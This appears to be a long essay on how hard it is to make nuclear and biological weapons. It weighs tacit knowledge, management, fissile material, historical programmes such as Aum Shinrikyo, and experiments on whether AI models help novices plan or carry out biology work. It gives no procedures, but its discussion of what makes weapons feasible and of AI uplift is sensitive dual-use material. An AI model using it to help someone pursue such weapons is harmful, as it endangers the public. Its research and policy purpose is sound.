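If making nuclear weapons depends on skills that exist only in people, those skills can die out, and the world could in that sense "uninvent" the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and producing the weapons for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them, even with complete written records.

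This happened on a small scale in the United States after 1958, when the country stopped testing for three years. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

MacKenzie and Spinardi attached three qualifications that weaken their conclusion a good deal. First, people would still know that a bomb is possible. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the thing had gone off, as Burr (2003) recalls in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*. Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that a country without a superpower's resources could succeed. Second, the nuclear power industry would keep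 many of the relevant skills alive. Third, somebody might find a shortcut to a crude weapon. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article published fifty years after Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi said that South Africa had to some extent taken such a shortcut.

If the tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons were lost, making them again would be slow and expensive, but not impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss as one part of a longer process in which a state would also have to give up the materials and institutions and change what the weapons mean to people.

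Michael Dennis, a historian of science, reached a similar view about states seeking their first nuclear weapon. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, his 2013 article in the CIA's journal, calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to act.

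Evidence that a lack of skill adds several years to a weapons programme is good support for the claim that a state can't have a bomb within two years, but it doesn't support the claim that the state can't have one at all.

Dennis also points out that the need for skill changes over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today laboratories buy a machine to do this. A programme may also be able to hire people with the skills it lacks, as Iran reportedly did when it brought in a scientist from the former Soviet weapons programme. An estimate of difficulty based on the skills a country had ten years ago may therefore be badly out of date.

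### Leaders who got in the way

If skill and equipment were the main obstacles, later programmes should have been easier than earlier ones. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to produce nuclear bombs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found the opposite in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which counts seventeen states that made a definite decision to get the bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by the time the book came out, in about seventeen years on average. Six had given up, and Iran's outcome was uncertain.

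The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be chance. Excluding Iran, ten of the sixteen programmes succeeded, and the probability that all seven early programmes would be among those ten by luck is about 1 in 95. The true probability is somewhat higher, because Hymans chose 1970 as the dividing line after seeing the data. The evidence that successful programmes came to take longer is weaker. The three later successes took 5 years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea. These times vary so widely that their average doesn't mean much. Hymans warns that all lists of this kind are unreliable, because governments hide what they did.

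He thinks political leaders ruined many of the later programmes by interfering in them. Scientists and engineers do this kind of work well when they can make technical decisions themselves and take pride in their profession. In a state with strong institutions, a leader who wants to overrule them meets resistance. Where one man controls everything, nobody can stop him from setting impossible deadlines or promoting flatterers, and the more he wants the bomb, the more likely he is to meddle.

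Hymans considers two other explanations for the slowdown, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and a lack of money, but both have problems. The treaty's inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown had begun. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and still failed, and Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the unsuccessful states were on average considerably richer at the start than the successful ones.

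China is the hardest case for Hymans, because Mao Zedong was the sort of ruler he would expect to wreck the project. Hymans credits its success to Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran it. Nie chose people for their expertise rather than their politics and described himself as the experts' servant. China tested its bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists from the nuclear programme to work on pig farms, so a slower programme under a merely competent manager might have missed its chance. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans added that the Communist Party could sometimes restrain Mao, whereas in Iraq "Saddam was the state".

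This is plausible, but anyone who explains China's success by an unusually good manager needs a way to recognise such a manager before the result is known. The later states also had problems besides management. Syria's apparent programme ended after Israel bombed a suspected reactor, and Iraq's collapsed when the country lost a war. Neither event shows that the programme would have failed if left alone. It is fair to conclude that bad management can slow a programme by many years. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of the book, Hibbs (2013) goes further and says that management will probably "make all the difference".

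### The Nth Country Experiment

The main evidence that designing a nuclear bomb is not so hard comes from a test that the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran on its own new recruits. In the early 1960s officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the chance that an unknown number of other states would get nuclear weapons. President Kennedy spoke in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers. The laboratory set out to learn whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets could produce a credible design. The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

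The Nth Country Experiment began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The rules, which the National Security Archive (2025) describes from declassified documents, required them to design a weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations even if the nation built only a few. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to communicate in writing with the committee that supervised them, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

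The laboratory expected the experiment to last one year. It lasted almost three, although the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total. They could have finished sooner with the easier of two approaches, but they chose the harder one, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about an appealing scientific problem and more about quick results.

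Nobody built the weapon. The physicists held a "hypothetical test" and then toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of a television news programme. Dobson remembered that they learned the outcome after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

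For years this recollection was the best public evidence that the design would have worked, since censors had removed the conclusions from the official report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued that people were wrong to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. The surviving fragments of the reviewers' critique are unfavourable. The reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations differed from two of the team's figures, and that the team's confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought that only the three physicists were on record at the time as believing the design would work as planned. He guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most.

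The documents released in January 2025 weaken part of this argument, because they show that officials did call the experiment a success at the time. In a heavily censored report on the tour, Dobson, Selden and Frank's *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Frank says that the experiment succeeded and that this fact is not secret. According to a State Department notice of one briefing, the three had also achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". But the writer of the notice was only repeating what they had heard from Livermore, and neither document explains how good a design had to be to count as a success. We still don't know how large the explosion would have been, or how sure the laboratory was that there would have been one.

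The result also may not apply to other people. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had an excellent technical library, and they recorded some possible leaks of secret information, though censors have removed the details. There was only one team, and its success shows that such a team could design a bomb, but there would have been a 10 per cent chance of this result even if only one such team in ten would have succeeded.

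### Why both sides can be right

The experiment tested whether a small team could produce a design on paper, while the histories record how long whole countries took to produce a working bomb, so the two kinds of evidence hardly conflict. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and twenty years later three physicists at Livermore, with better literature to draw on, apparently solved many of them. The other 3,000 people at Los Alamos were mostly doing work that the Livermore physicists never had to attempt.

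The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had factories, laboratories and a place to run tests. An appendix to their report estimated that the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. Running those plants for one year would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour as the entire design. Wellerstein similarly argues that designing a weapon on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed.

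Although Frank's verdict supports the optimists, he already accepted much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi later argued. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

The experiment weakens the claim that a group couldn't build a weapon because the design is secret, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a group couldn't manufacture what it had designed. Decades after the experiment, Selden, who had gone on to become the US Air Force's chief scientist, thought that terrorists could certainly make a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources", a condition that excludes most groups.

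### What a slow programme shows

People who argue that a weapon is too hard to make often cite a country that tried for years and failed. How strongly this supports their argument depends on why the country failed.

| What held the programme back | What would remove the obstacle | Who else faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skills | Practice, hiring, or equipment that does the job | Others who lack the same skills |
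| No fissile material | Production, purchase or theft | Everyone who has none |
| Too little money | A bigger budget or cheaper technology | Others who are as poor |
| Interference by leaders | A new leader, or a manager who can resist | Other badly run programmes |
| Sabotage or attack | Better concealment, or an end to the attacks | Those whom a hostile power finds and is willing to attack |

Iraq shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. It bought advanced equipment from Western companies, collected the published literature and had plenty of computers, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise a shortage of skilled people. Hymans blames Saddam Hussein, whose distrust and bullying wore down initially enthusiastic scientists. Dennis notes that Iraq enriched uranium by a method that had been slow even for the Americans in the 1940s. In 1981 an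 Israeli air raid also destroyed Iraq's unfinished reactor. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the raid may have deprived the programme of its intended supply of plutonium, while Hymans thinks the reactor was no real threat and the raid provoked Iraq into starting a secret weapons project.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Iraq lacked skills, it could have sped up by recruiting foreigners. If Saddam was the problem, he would have hindered foreign recruits too, but a successor might have done much better. An analyst who knows only that Iraq spent ten years and failed can't tell which forecast is right, or whether a well-managed group elsewhere would also fail.

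Hymans thinks we should be sceptical of claims that terrorists could easily build the bomb, since so many states have found it hard. This is reasonable if terrorists face the same obstacles. But he attributes the states' difficulties to rulers who interfere with large bureaucracies. A small group of committed experts might not have that problem, though it would have others, above all a lack of fissile material.

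The total time can also hide how long each task took. Suppose a state needs eight years to produce fissile material and four to learn how to build a bomb, and does both at once. It will have a bomb after eight years, and an outsider may conclude that building a bomb takes eight years. But a group that stole the material could build one in four years.

A programme that already had the material is a better test. According to Hymans, only India had ready access to separated fissile material when it started, and it still took ten years to reach its 1974 test. This could mean that the remaining work was hard, or that India was in no great hurry. Iraq's last attempt is more informative, because Iraq was certainly in a hurry. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it tried to make a single bomb within months, using enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied earlier. Hymans reports that the attempt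 ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. So having the material didn't make the rest easy, at least for a badly managed programme with a few months to work.

### Why fissile material makes the difference

The need for fissile material is a much firmer basis than a lack of skill for concluding that a nuclear weapon is too hard to make, because every group needs the material for every design. If a group has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the material, its chance of making a nuclear weapon is at most one in 1,000, however skilled it is.

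Producing fissile material takes a huge industrial effort. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford reached 45,000. One former inspector called Iraq's programme among the most expensive industrial undertakings in history for the amount of material it produced, and it yielded no highly enriched uranium. Plants on this scale need unusual equipment and a great deal of power or labour, which outsiders can look for. Outsiders have overlooked large programmes before, including Iraq's, but a small group probably could not build such plants. Better instructions, whether from a textbook, an expert or an AI model, cannot replace the material.

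The weak point in the claim is that a group might steal or buy fissile material. The evidence that a group couldn't produce the material is very strong, but whether it could obtain any depends on how well every government guards its stocks. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing soon after the Soviet Union broke up, saw alarming signs that control there was failing. If a group did get enough material, the remaining question would be how much skill a bomb requires, and experts disagree about that. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that a crude weapon would then require only equipment and knowledge that anyone could obtain. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, arguing that the group would need people with experience in several fields and would probably still run into serious problems.

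Anyone who says that a group can't make a nuclear weapon should explain separately why it would fail to get the material and why it would fail to use it. Governments can check the first explanation because they can count and weigh uranium and plutonium, and a stock doesn't grow unless somebody runs a plant.

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material, because their starting materials occur in nature. Living organisms also reproduce, so a small sample can become a large one. A claim that a group couldn't make a biological weapon therefore has to rest much more on its members' lack of know-how, which they may later acquire.

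## What biological and chemical weapons programmes show about difficulty

The fullest argument that a lack of know-how stops people from making biological weapons comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University. Between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed people who had worked on biological weapons for the United States or the Soviet Union, including scientists, technicians and managers. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) draws on these interviews, archives and published histories to compare five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that the work was slow and expensive, and that the results rarely matched the investment.

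She thinks officials misjudge biological weapons because they use a method that suits nuclear ones. They ask whether a group can get the materials, the equipment and the scientific literature. A group can usually get all three for a biological weapon, so officials conclude that the weapon is easy to make. In her account, the hard part is using these things. Living organisms change and respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so a programme has to learn by trial and error. Experience with one organism is little help with another, so a group that switches organisms after a failure has to start learning again.

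### What the documents left out

Some of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence on barriers to bioweapons comes from the trouble Soviet institutes had when they took over one another's work. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes an institute that had developed an anthrax weapon and sent another institute a sample and 400 pages of documents. The second institute tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. The developers then came to help, but it took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the one they had designed.

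The professionals at the second institute had detailed instructions and eventually worked alongside the inventors. But they were setting up production for a superpower, so we can't infer from the five years how long a small group with modest aims would need.

Newcomers were also slow to learn. When the Soviet Union opened a virus laboratory in the 1970s, it recruited leading scientists from the local university. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Veterans of the American weapons programme, who had nobody to teach them, said they needed about twenty years to feel they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

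Besides tacit knowledge, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes what she calls communal knowledge, which a team has together but no single member has. This led her to criticise a policy she had once supported. After the Soviet Union broke up, foreign governments paid its weapons scientists to stay in their old laboratories so that they wouldn't go to work for Iran or North Korea. Where the important knowledge was communal, the payments kept together the teams that could have made weapons again.

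Kathleen Vogel, who worked with her on the interviews, found similar problems in civilian science. In 2002 researchers in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and commentators worried that they had given terrorists a blueprint. Universities routinely teach the procedure that the experiment depended on, but Vogel found that some people in the laboratory did it much better than others. A visiting scientist from Belgium learned it during a year there, but couldn't repeat it after returning home. Even the New York laboratory sometimes failed without knowing why. Vogel's 2013 book, *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, criticises the "technological frame", the habit of judging a threat by its technical ingredients and ignoring the people who would have to use them.

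Experts can overlook these difficulties too. Soon after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said of course they could. She asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Veterans of the American weapons programme changed their minds in the same way.

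Their second answers are better informed but not necessarily right. Someone who goes through a task looking for obstacles will find them, and may think less hard about ways round them.

### Organisation and secrecy

Skilled people achieve little if they can't work together. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that secrecy makes working together much harder. A secret programme keeps its staff apart, so someone who is stuck may never learn that a colleague has already solved the problem. Its leaders also choose loyal people over competent ones. A dentist with no background in biology ran one of South Africa's facilities because the head of the programme trusted him.

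Soviet scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that colleagues had invented results to avoid punishment for slow progress, according to *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), the Arms Control Association's review of her book. The KGB had agents in the laboratories. She credits the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons with driving programmes into hiding, where they worked badly, although critics often call the treaty toothless because it has no inspection system.

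American weapons scientists had much more freedom before their programme ended in 1969, and regularly exchanged ideas with universities and companies. Their programme also disappointed her interviewees' military customers. She blames repeated reorganisations, poor coordination and a lack of interest from the top. These are her figures for all five programmes:

| Programme | Length | Cost | Result |
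|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, and no missiles |
| Soviet Union | 60 years | about $35 billion | Several weapons using well-known agents, none using engineered ones |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

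Her explanation for these results uses eight factors, three inside a programme (such as management style) and five outside it (such as foreign help and political support). With eight factors and only five cases, an analyst can always find a factor that explains why a programme did badly. One reviewer, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, wanted a table comparing all five programmes on every factor. She replied that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify them. That may be true, but such complexity makes it hard to predict which programme would succeed.

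### Did the programmes fail?

Montgomery's review appeared in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), in which five scholars discussed the book and its author replied. The reviewers all admired the book. One of them, Philip Egert, said that not a single case supported the popular warning that the world is one rogue microbiologist away from disaster.

The most serious criticism came from Jacques Hymans, whose own work on nuclear programmes supports hers. He complained that she never clearly defined success. A leak from a Soviet facility caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans thought it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book treats the Soviet anthrax weapon as unfinished for years afterwards. An army wants a weapon that it can aim and that won't harm its own soldiers, but somebody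 who just wants to kill a lot of people may not care about either. A programme could therefore fall short of what its generals wanted and still be able to cause a catastrophe.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a working weapon, in a footnote, as one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects". By this definition the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and the other three failed. She added that Sverdlovsk was an accident involving an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon.

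This clarifies her classification but doesn't resolve Hymans's worry. If an unfinished agent could have killed tens of thousands of people by accident, the unsolved problems that kept the Soviet Union from having a proper weapon offer little protection. Her definition also makes the Soviet record look less like a failure. Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion, cites a report that the country produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria.

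South Africa's result is open to a different objection. Hymans points out that its programme was meant to supply poisons for assassinations, and did. He accepts that it might not have managed anything bigger, but its leaders would have organised it differently if they had wanted that.

Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she says. He suggested that it was so large and fragmented that its scientists could avoid interference from Moscow, while Iraq's scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. She agreed that some Soviet directors had shielded their staff, but denied that freedom was the main explanation. South Africa's programme was completely free of political and military control, and its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself.

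This dispute matters because bad management is easier to fix than the unpredictability of living things. Montgomery noted that the Soviet programme's failure with engineered agents was a poor test of whether anyone could make them, because the programme had so many problems. If organisation was the main obstacle, a well-run programme should do much better than the five in the table.

Montgomery also wondered whether governments should let their enemies waste money on weapons that won't work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley strongly disagreed, writing that "Bioweapons are not unfeasible" and that what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another. In another review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) also takes her to mean that large-scale production can happen but is more likely in some settings than others.

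Other sceptics go further. Security Debrief quotes Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, as saying that four men in a cave will "never, ever, ever" create such weapons from scratch. He may well be right, but his example is among the weakest attackers imaginable.

### How much five cases can prove

Suppose that all five programmes had failed, that each had the same chance of success, and that the result of one had no effect on the others. If the chance of success was p, the probability of five failures was (1 − p)⁵. The highest value of p that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

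p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own definition, two of the five programmes succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 81 per cent. Even if all five had failed, the upper limit would be 45 per cent. Someone worried about small programmes might leave out the superpowers, which leaves three failures and a limit of 63 per cent. Only one of the five was a terrorist group, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 per cent. Bringing the limit below 1 per cent would take 299 failures and no successes.

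These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. Counting successes and failures also leaves out most of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley learned. A programme that failed at every stage was further from success than one that failed only at the last stage, and her interviews help to explain why the work was slow. The case for difficulty has to rest on these details, because there are too few programmes for the count alone to support it.

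The five programmes weren't comparable trials, because they had different goals and budgets. They also leave out the British and French programmes, which ended decades ago. According to Hymans, the book says that Iraq, South Africa and Aum all organised their work much as the Soviet Union did. If so, their failures partly had the same cause, so they were not independent.

There may also be programmes that nobody knows about. Unknown terrorist programmes are more likely to have failed than succeeded, because a group that succeeded would probably have used its weapon, so the known cases may make terrorists look more capable than they are. This reasoning doesn't apply to states, which can build a weapon and keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did. All five programmes also began in the twentieth century, before many of today's tools for working with DNA existed.

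### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite Aum more than any other case. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied the end of the world. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, he decided to hasten the end with weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the cult went about this, based on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, some of whom were on death row.

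Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the findings of the study, which he worked on in its early stages. The cult had about two dozen properties in Japan and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out its crimes themselves. The head of the biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral research on viruses, but the cult chose to work with bacteria, with which he had no practical experience.

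In 1990 and again in 1993, cult members released what they hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The police collected samples after neighbours complained about a smell, but nobody tested them until 1995.

The cult did make chemical weapons that worked. It killed people with the nerve agent sarin on several occasions, most famously on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that the subway attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

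Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, attributed the difference to the skills each weapon requires. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The comparison is unusually useful because both programmes had the same money, leader and need for secrecy, although differences in staff may explain some of the gap.

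Sceptics take Aum as proof that terrorists can't make such weapons. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, the security analyst Peter Bergen points out that the cult had scientists and a lot of money, attacked a crowded underground railway, and still killed only 13 people. He also cites Islamic State, which at its height had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but made nothing more advanced than chlorine bombs and weak mustard gas. Aum's leader, Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

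People who worry more about terrorism point to Aum's incompetence. Bleek finds grounds for "both comfort and concern", because the cult failed as much through its own mistakes as through the difficulty of the task, and another group may make fewer mistakes. Aum also kept trying after each failure, and its biological attacks went unnoticed. Danzig and his colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

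Bleek also calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had avoided the mistake that stopped it, another mistake would probably have stopped it instead. This is strong evidence that Aum was far from a working biological weapon. It is much weaker evidence about how a careful group would do, because Aum made so many avoidable mistakes that its failure doesn't show which obstacles were hard.

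It is also easy to overstate either the success or the failure of Aum's chemical programme, because the judgement depends on how many deaths the claim was about. In 1990, it would have been wrong to say that a cult couldn't make nerve gas and kill people with it, but right, at least about this cult, to say that it couldn't kill thousands.

The only other known attempt outside a government programme that resembles Aum's biological attacks is the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government and had access to secure laboratories. His case supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that skill is what matters, since he had the experience that Aum lacked. It also shows that a group may not need to spend years acquiring the skill if it can recruit someone who already has it. Still, five deaths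 is far from a catastrophe. Bergen notes that a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

### Can the know-how be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey challenge this view because they think AI models can describe much of the know-how in words. They divide the know-how into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures.

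Brent and McKelvey's main example, Anders Breivik, had to do more than follow instructions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about their report, describes how he chose between alternatives, solved unexpected problems, and kept notes that were partly a diary and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. If they are right, someone as persistent as Breivik could teach himself the biology too.

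A complex task is not always harder to learn than a simple one, which weakens the comparison. The Belgian visitor failed at a procedure simple enough to teach to students. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about living organisms also applies here. Chemicals are more stable, so a self-taught chemist, unlike a self-taught biologist, can expect much the same result from repeating a procedure exactly. Aum's record suggests that a group can succeed in chemistry and fail completely in biology.

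Breivik's history doesn't support Brent and McKelvey's argument much either. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, particularly anthrax, but there is no evidence that he had any or could have made them. He attacked with a bomb and guns, perhaps because he preferred them, so his choice doesn't prove that he couldn't have made a biological weapon. But he isn't an example of someone who taught himself to make one.

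Both sides have studied the making of poliovirus, and they reached opposite conclusions. Vogel found that it depended on a skill that people struggled to pass on even when they worked side by side. Brent and McKelvey judged that AI models gave accurate guidance on making the virus from synthetic DNA. Both findings can be true, because accurate guidance may not be enough. The Soviet institute with the 400 pages is the best historical example of detailed guidance that wasn't enough. Unlike a document, an AI model can answer questions, but so could the weapon's inventors, and the work still took three more years after they arrived.

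The New York laboratory in Vogel's case couldn't explain all of its failures, so some of its trouble wasn't a matter of tacit knowledge. If nobody knows why a procedure fails, neither a teacher nor an AI model can pass on the missing knowledge. A group can still get past such a problem by trying repeatedly, as the laboratory did. Doing so depends more on patience and money, which Aum had in plenty, than on a teacher.

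Brent and McKelvey make a stronger argument when they criticise safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the barrier depends on the group's expertise. In her view, a group with none might face a learning curve so steep that the task would be impossible, but trained biologists would have less to learn, and former weapons scientists less still. Assessments that cite the need for tacit knowledge without specifying who the attackers are omit the most important part of her argument.

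### What expert achievements change

Scientists keep doing things in the laboratory that sceptics once thought impossible. Bergen reports that researchers at Stanford University used AI to design 16 new viruses and then made them, which shows that AI can design a working virus. The viruses aren't dangerous to people, and doctors might one day use similar ones to kill harmful bacteria.

The achievement is much weaker evidence of what a novice could do, because the Stanford researchers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory and could tell whether their results were any good. Published work also may not show how long it took. Egert mentions a famous and controversial bird flu experiment that filled eight pages of the journal *Science* but took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out.

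Designing something is also easier than making it. In 2022, scientists at an American drug company used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons instead, and within hours it had listed thousands of possible ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that the company hadn't made any of them, and that drug companies often find that molecules that look promising on paper fail in practice. Her objection doesn't apply to the Stanford work, because those researchers made what the AI had designed.

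Even so, a success by experts can help others by proving that something is possible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories couldn't match, and some Western scientists suspected them of lying. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian visitor obtained the same results in front of British colleagues. The British still needed about a year to reproduce them, but they now knew the effort was worthwhile. A terrorist group that has failed repeatedly may also be more likely to continue if it knows that someone else has succeeded.

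Experts disagree about how quickly such abilities spread. Dennis says that copying DNA once needed an exceptionally skilled technician and now needs only a machine, which suggests that a rare skill can become common within a few decades. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the machine has changed less than that. One of her former students found that it automates only one step, and that people still have to deal with the problems it creates. She similarly thinks AI is useful only to someone who can tell when its answers are wrong.

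She wanted people to ask how much a new tool helps a particular user, whether by half a per cent or by ten. She didn't claim that AI would never help anyone make a biological weapon, and she said she would worry about a technology that made living agents behave more predictably. Like Landau when asked about atomic energy, she told other people which discovery should make them reconsider.

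## Experiments on whether AI helps novices

Researchers can test how much a tool helps a particular user, which is the question Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wanted people to ask. Since 2024, several groups have compared volunteers given an AI model with volunteers given only the internet. In most of these experiments the volunteers wrote plans or answered questions, and in the more recent of those, the people with AI did much better. In the largest experiment in a real laboratory, the people with AI did not do much better, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful amount of help.

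### The planning studies of 2024

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked twelve teams of three people to spend seven weeks planning a biological attack in an invented scenario. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts scored how workable each plan was. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans were generally unworkable with or without AI.

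The study had only four teams for each set of tools, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that refused less often. Everyone answered questions about the stages of making and using a biological weapon, and assessors marked the answers out of ten for accuracy and completeness. With GPT-4, the experts' average marks were 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' were 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded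 that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

People soon cited these results for more than they could support. RAND announced in a press release that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack, although its study had only compared written plans. In their sceptical review, Sara Hooker and colleagues drew on both studies when they judged that the tools of the time posed no immediate risk. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) lists the RAND study among works on the concern that AI might help novices cause harm.

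### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the biggest public test of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the test in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

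A statistician randomly assigned 76 of the 153 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The researchers then told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need. Participants could not ask anyone for help, even online. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

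The participants attempted five harmless tasks. Three formed a core sequence that stood in for the work of making a virus, and the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure before the trial began.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
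| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
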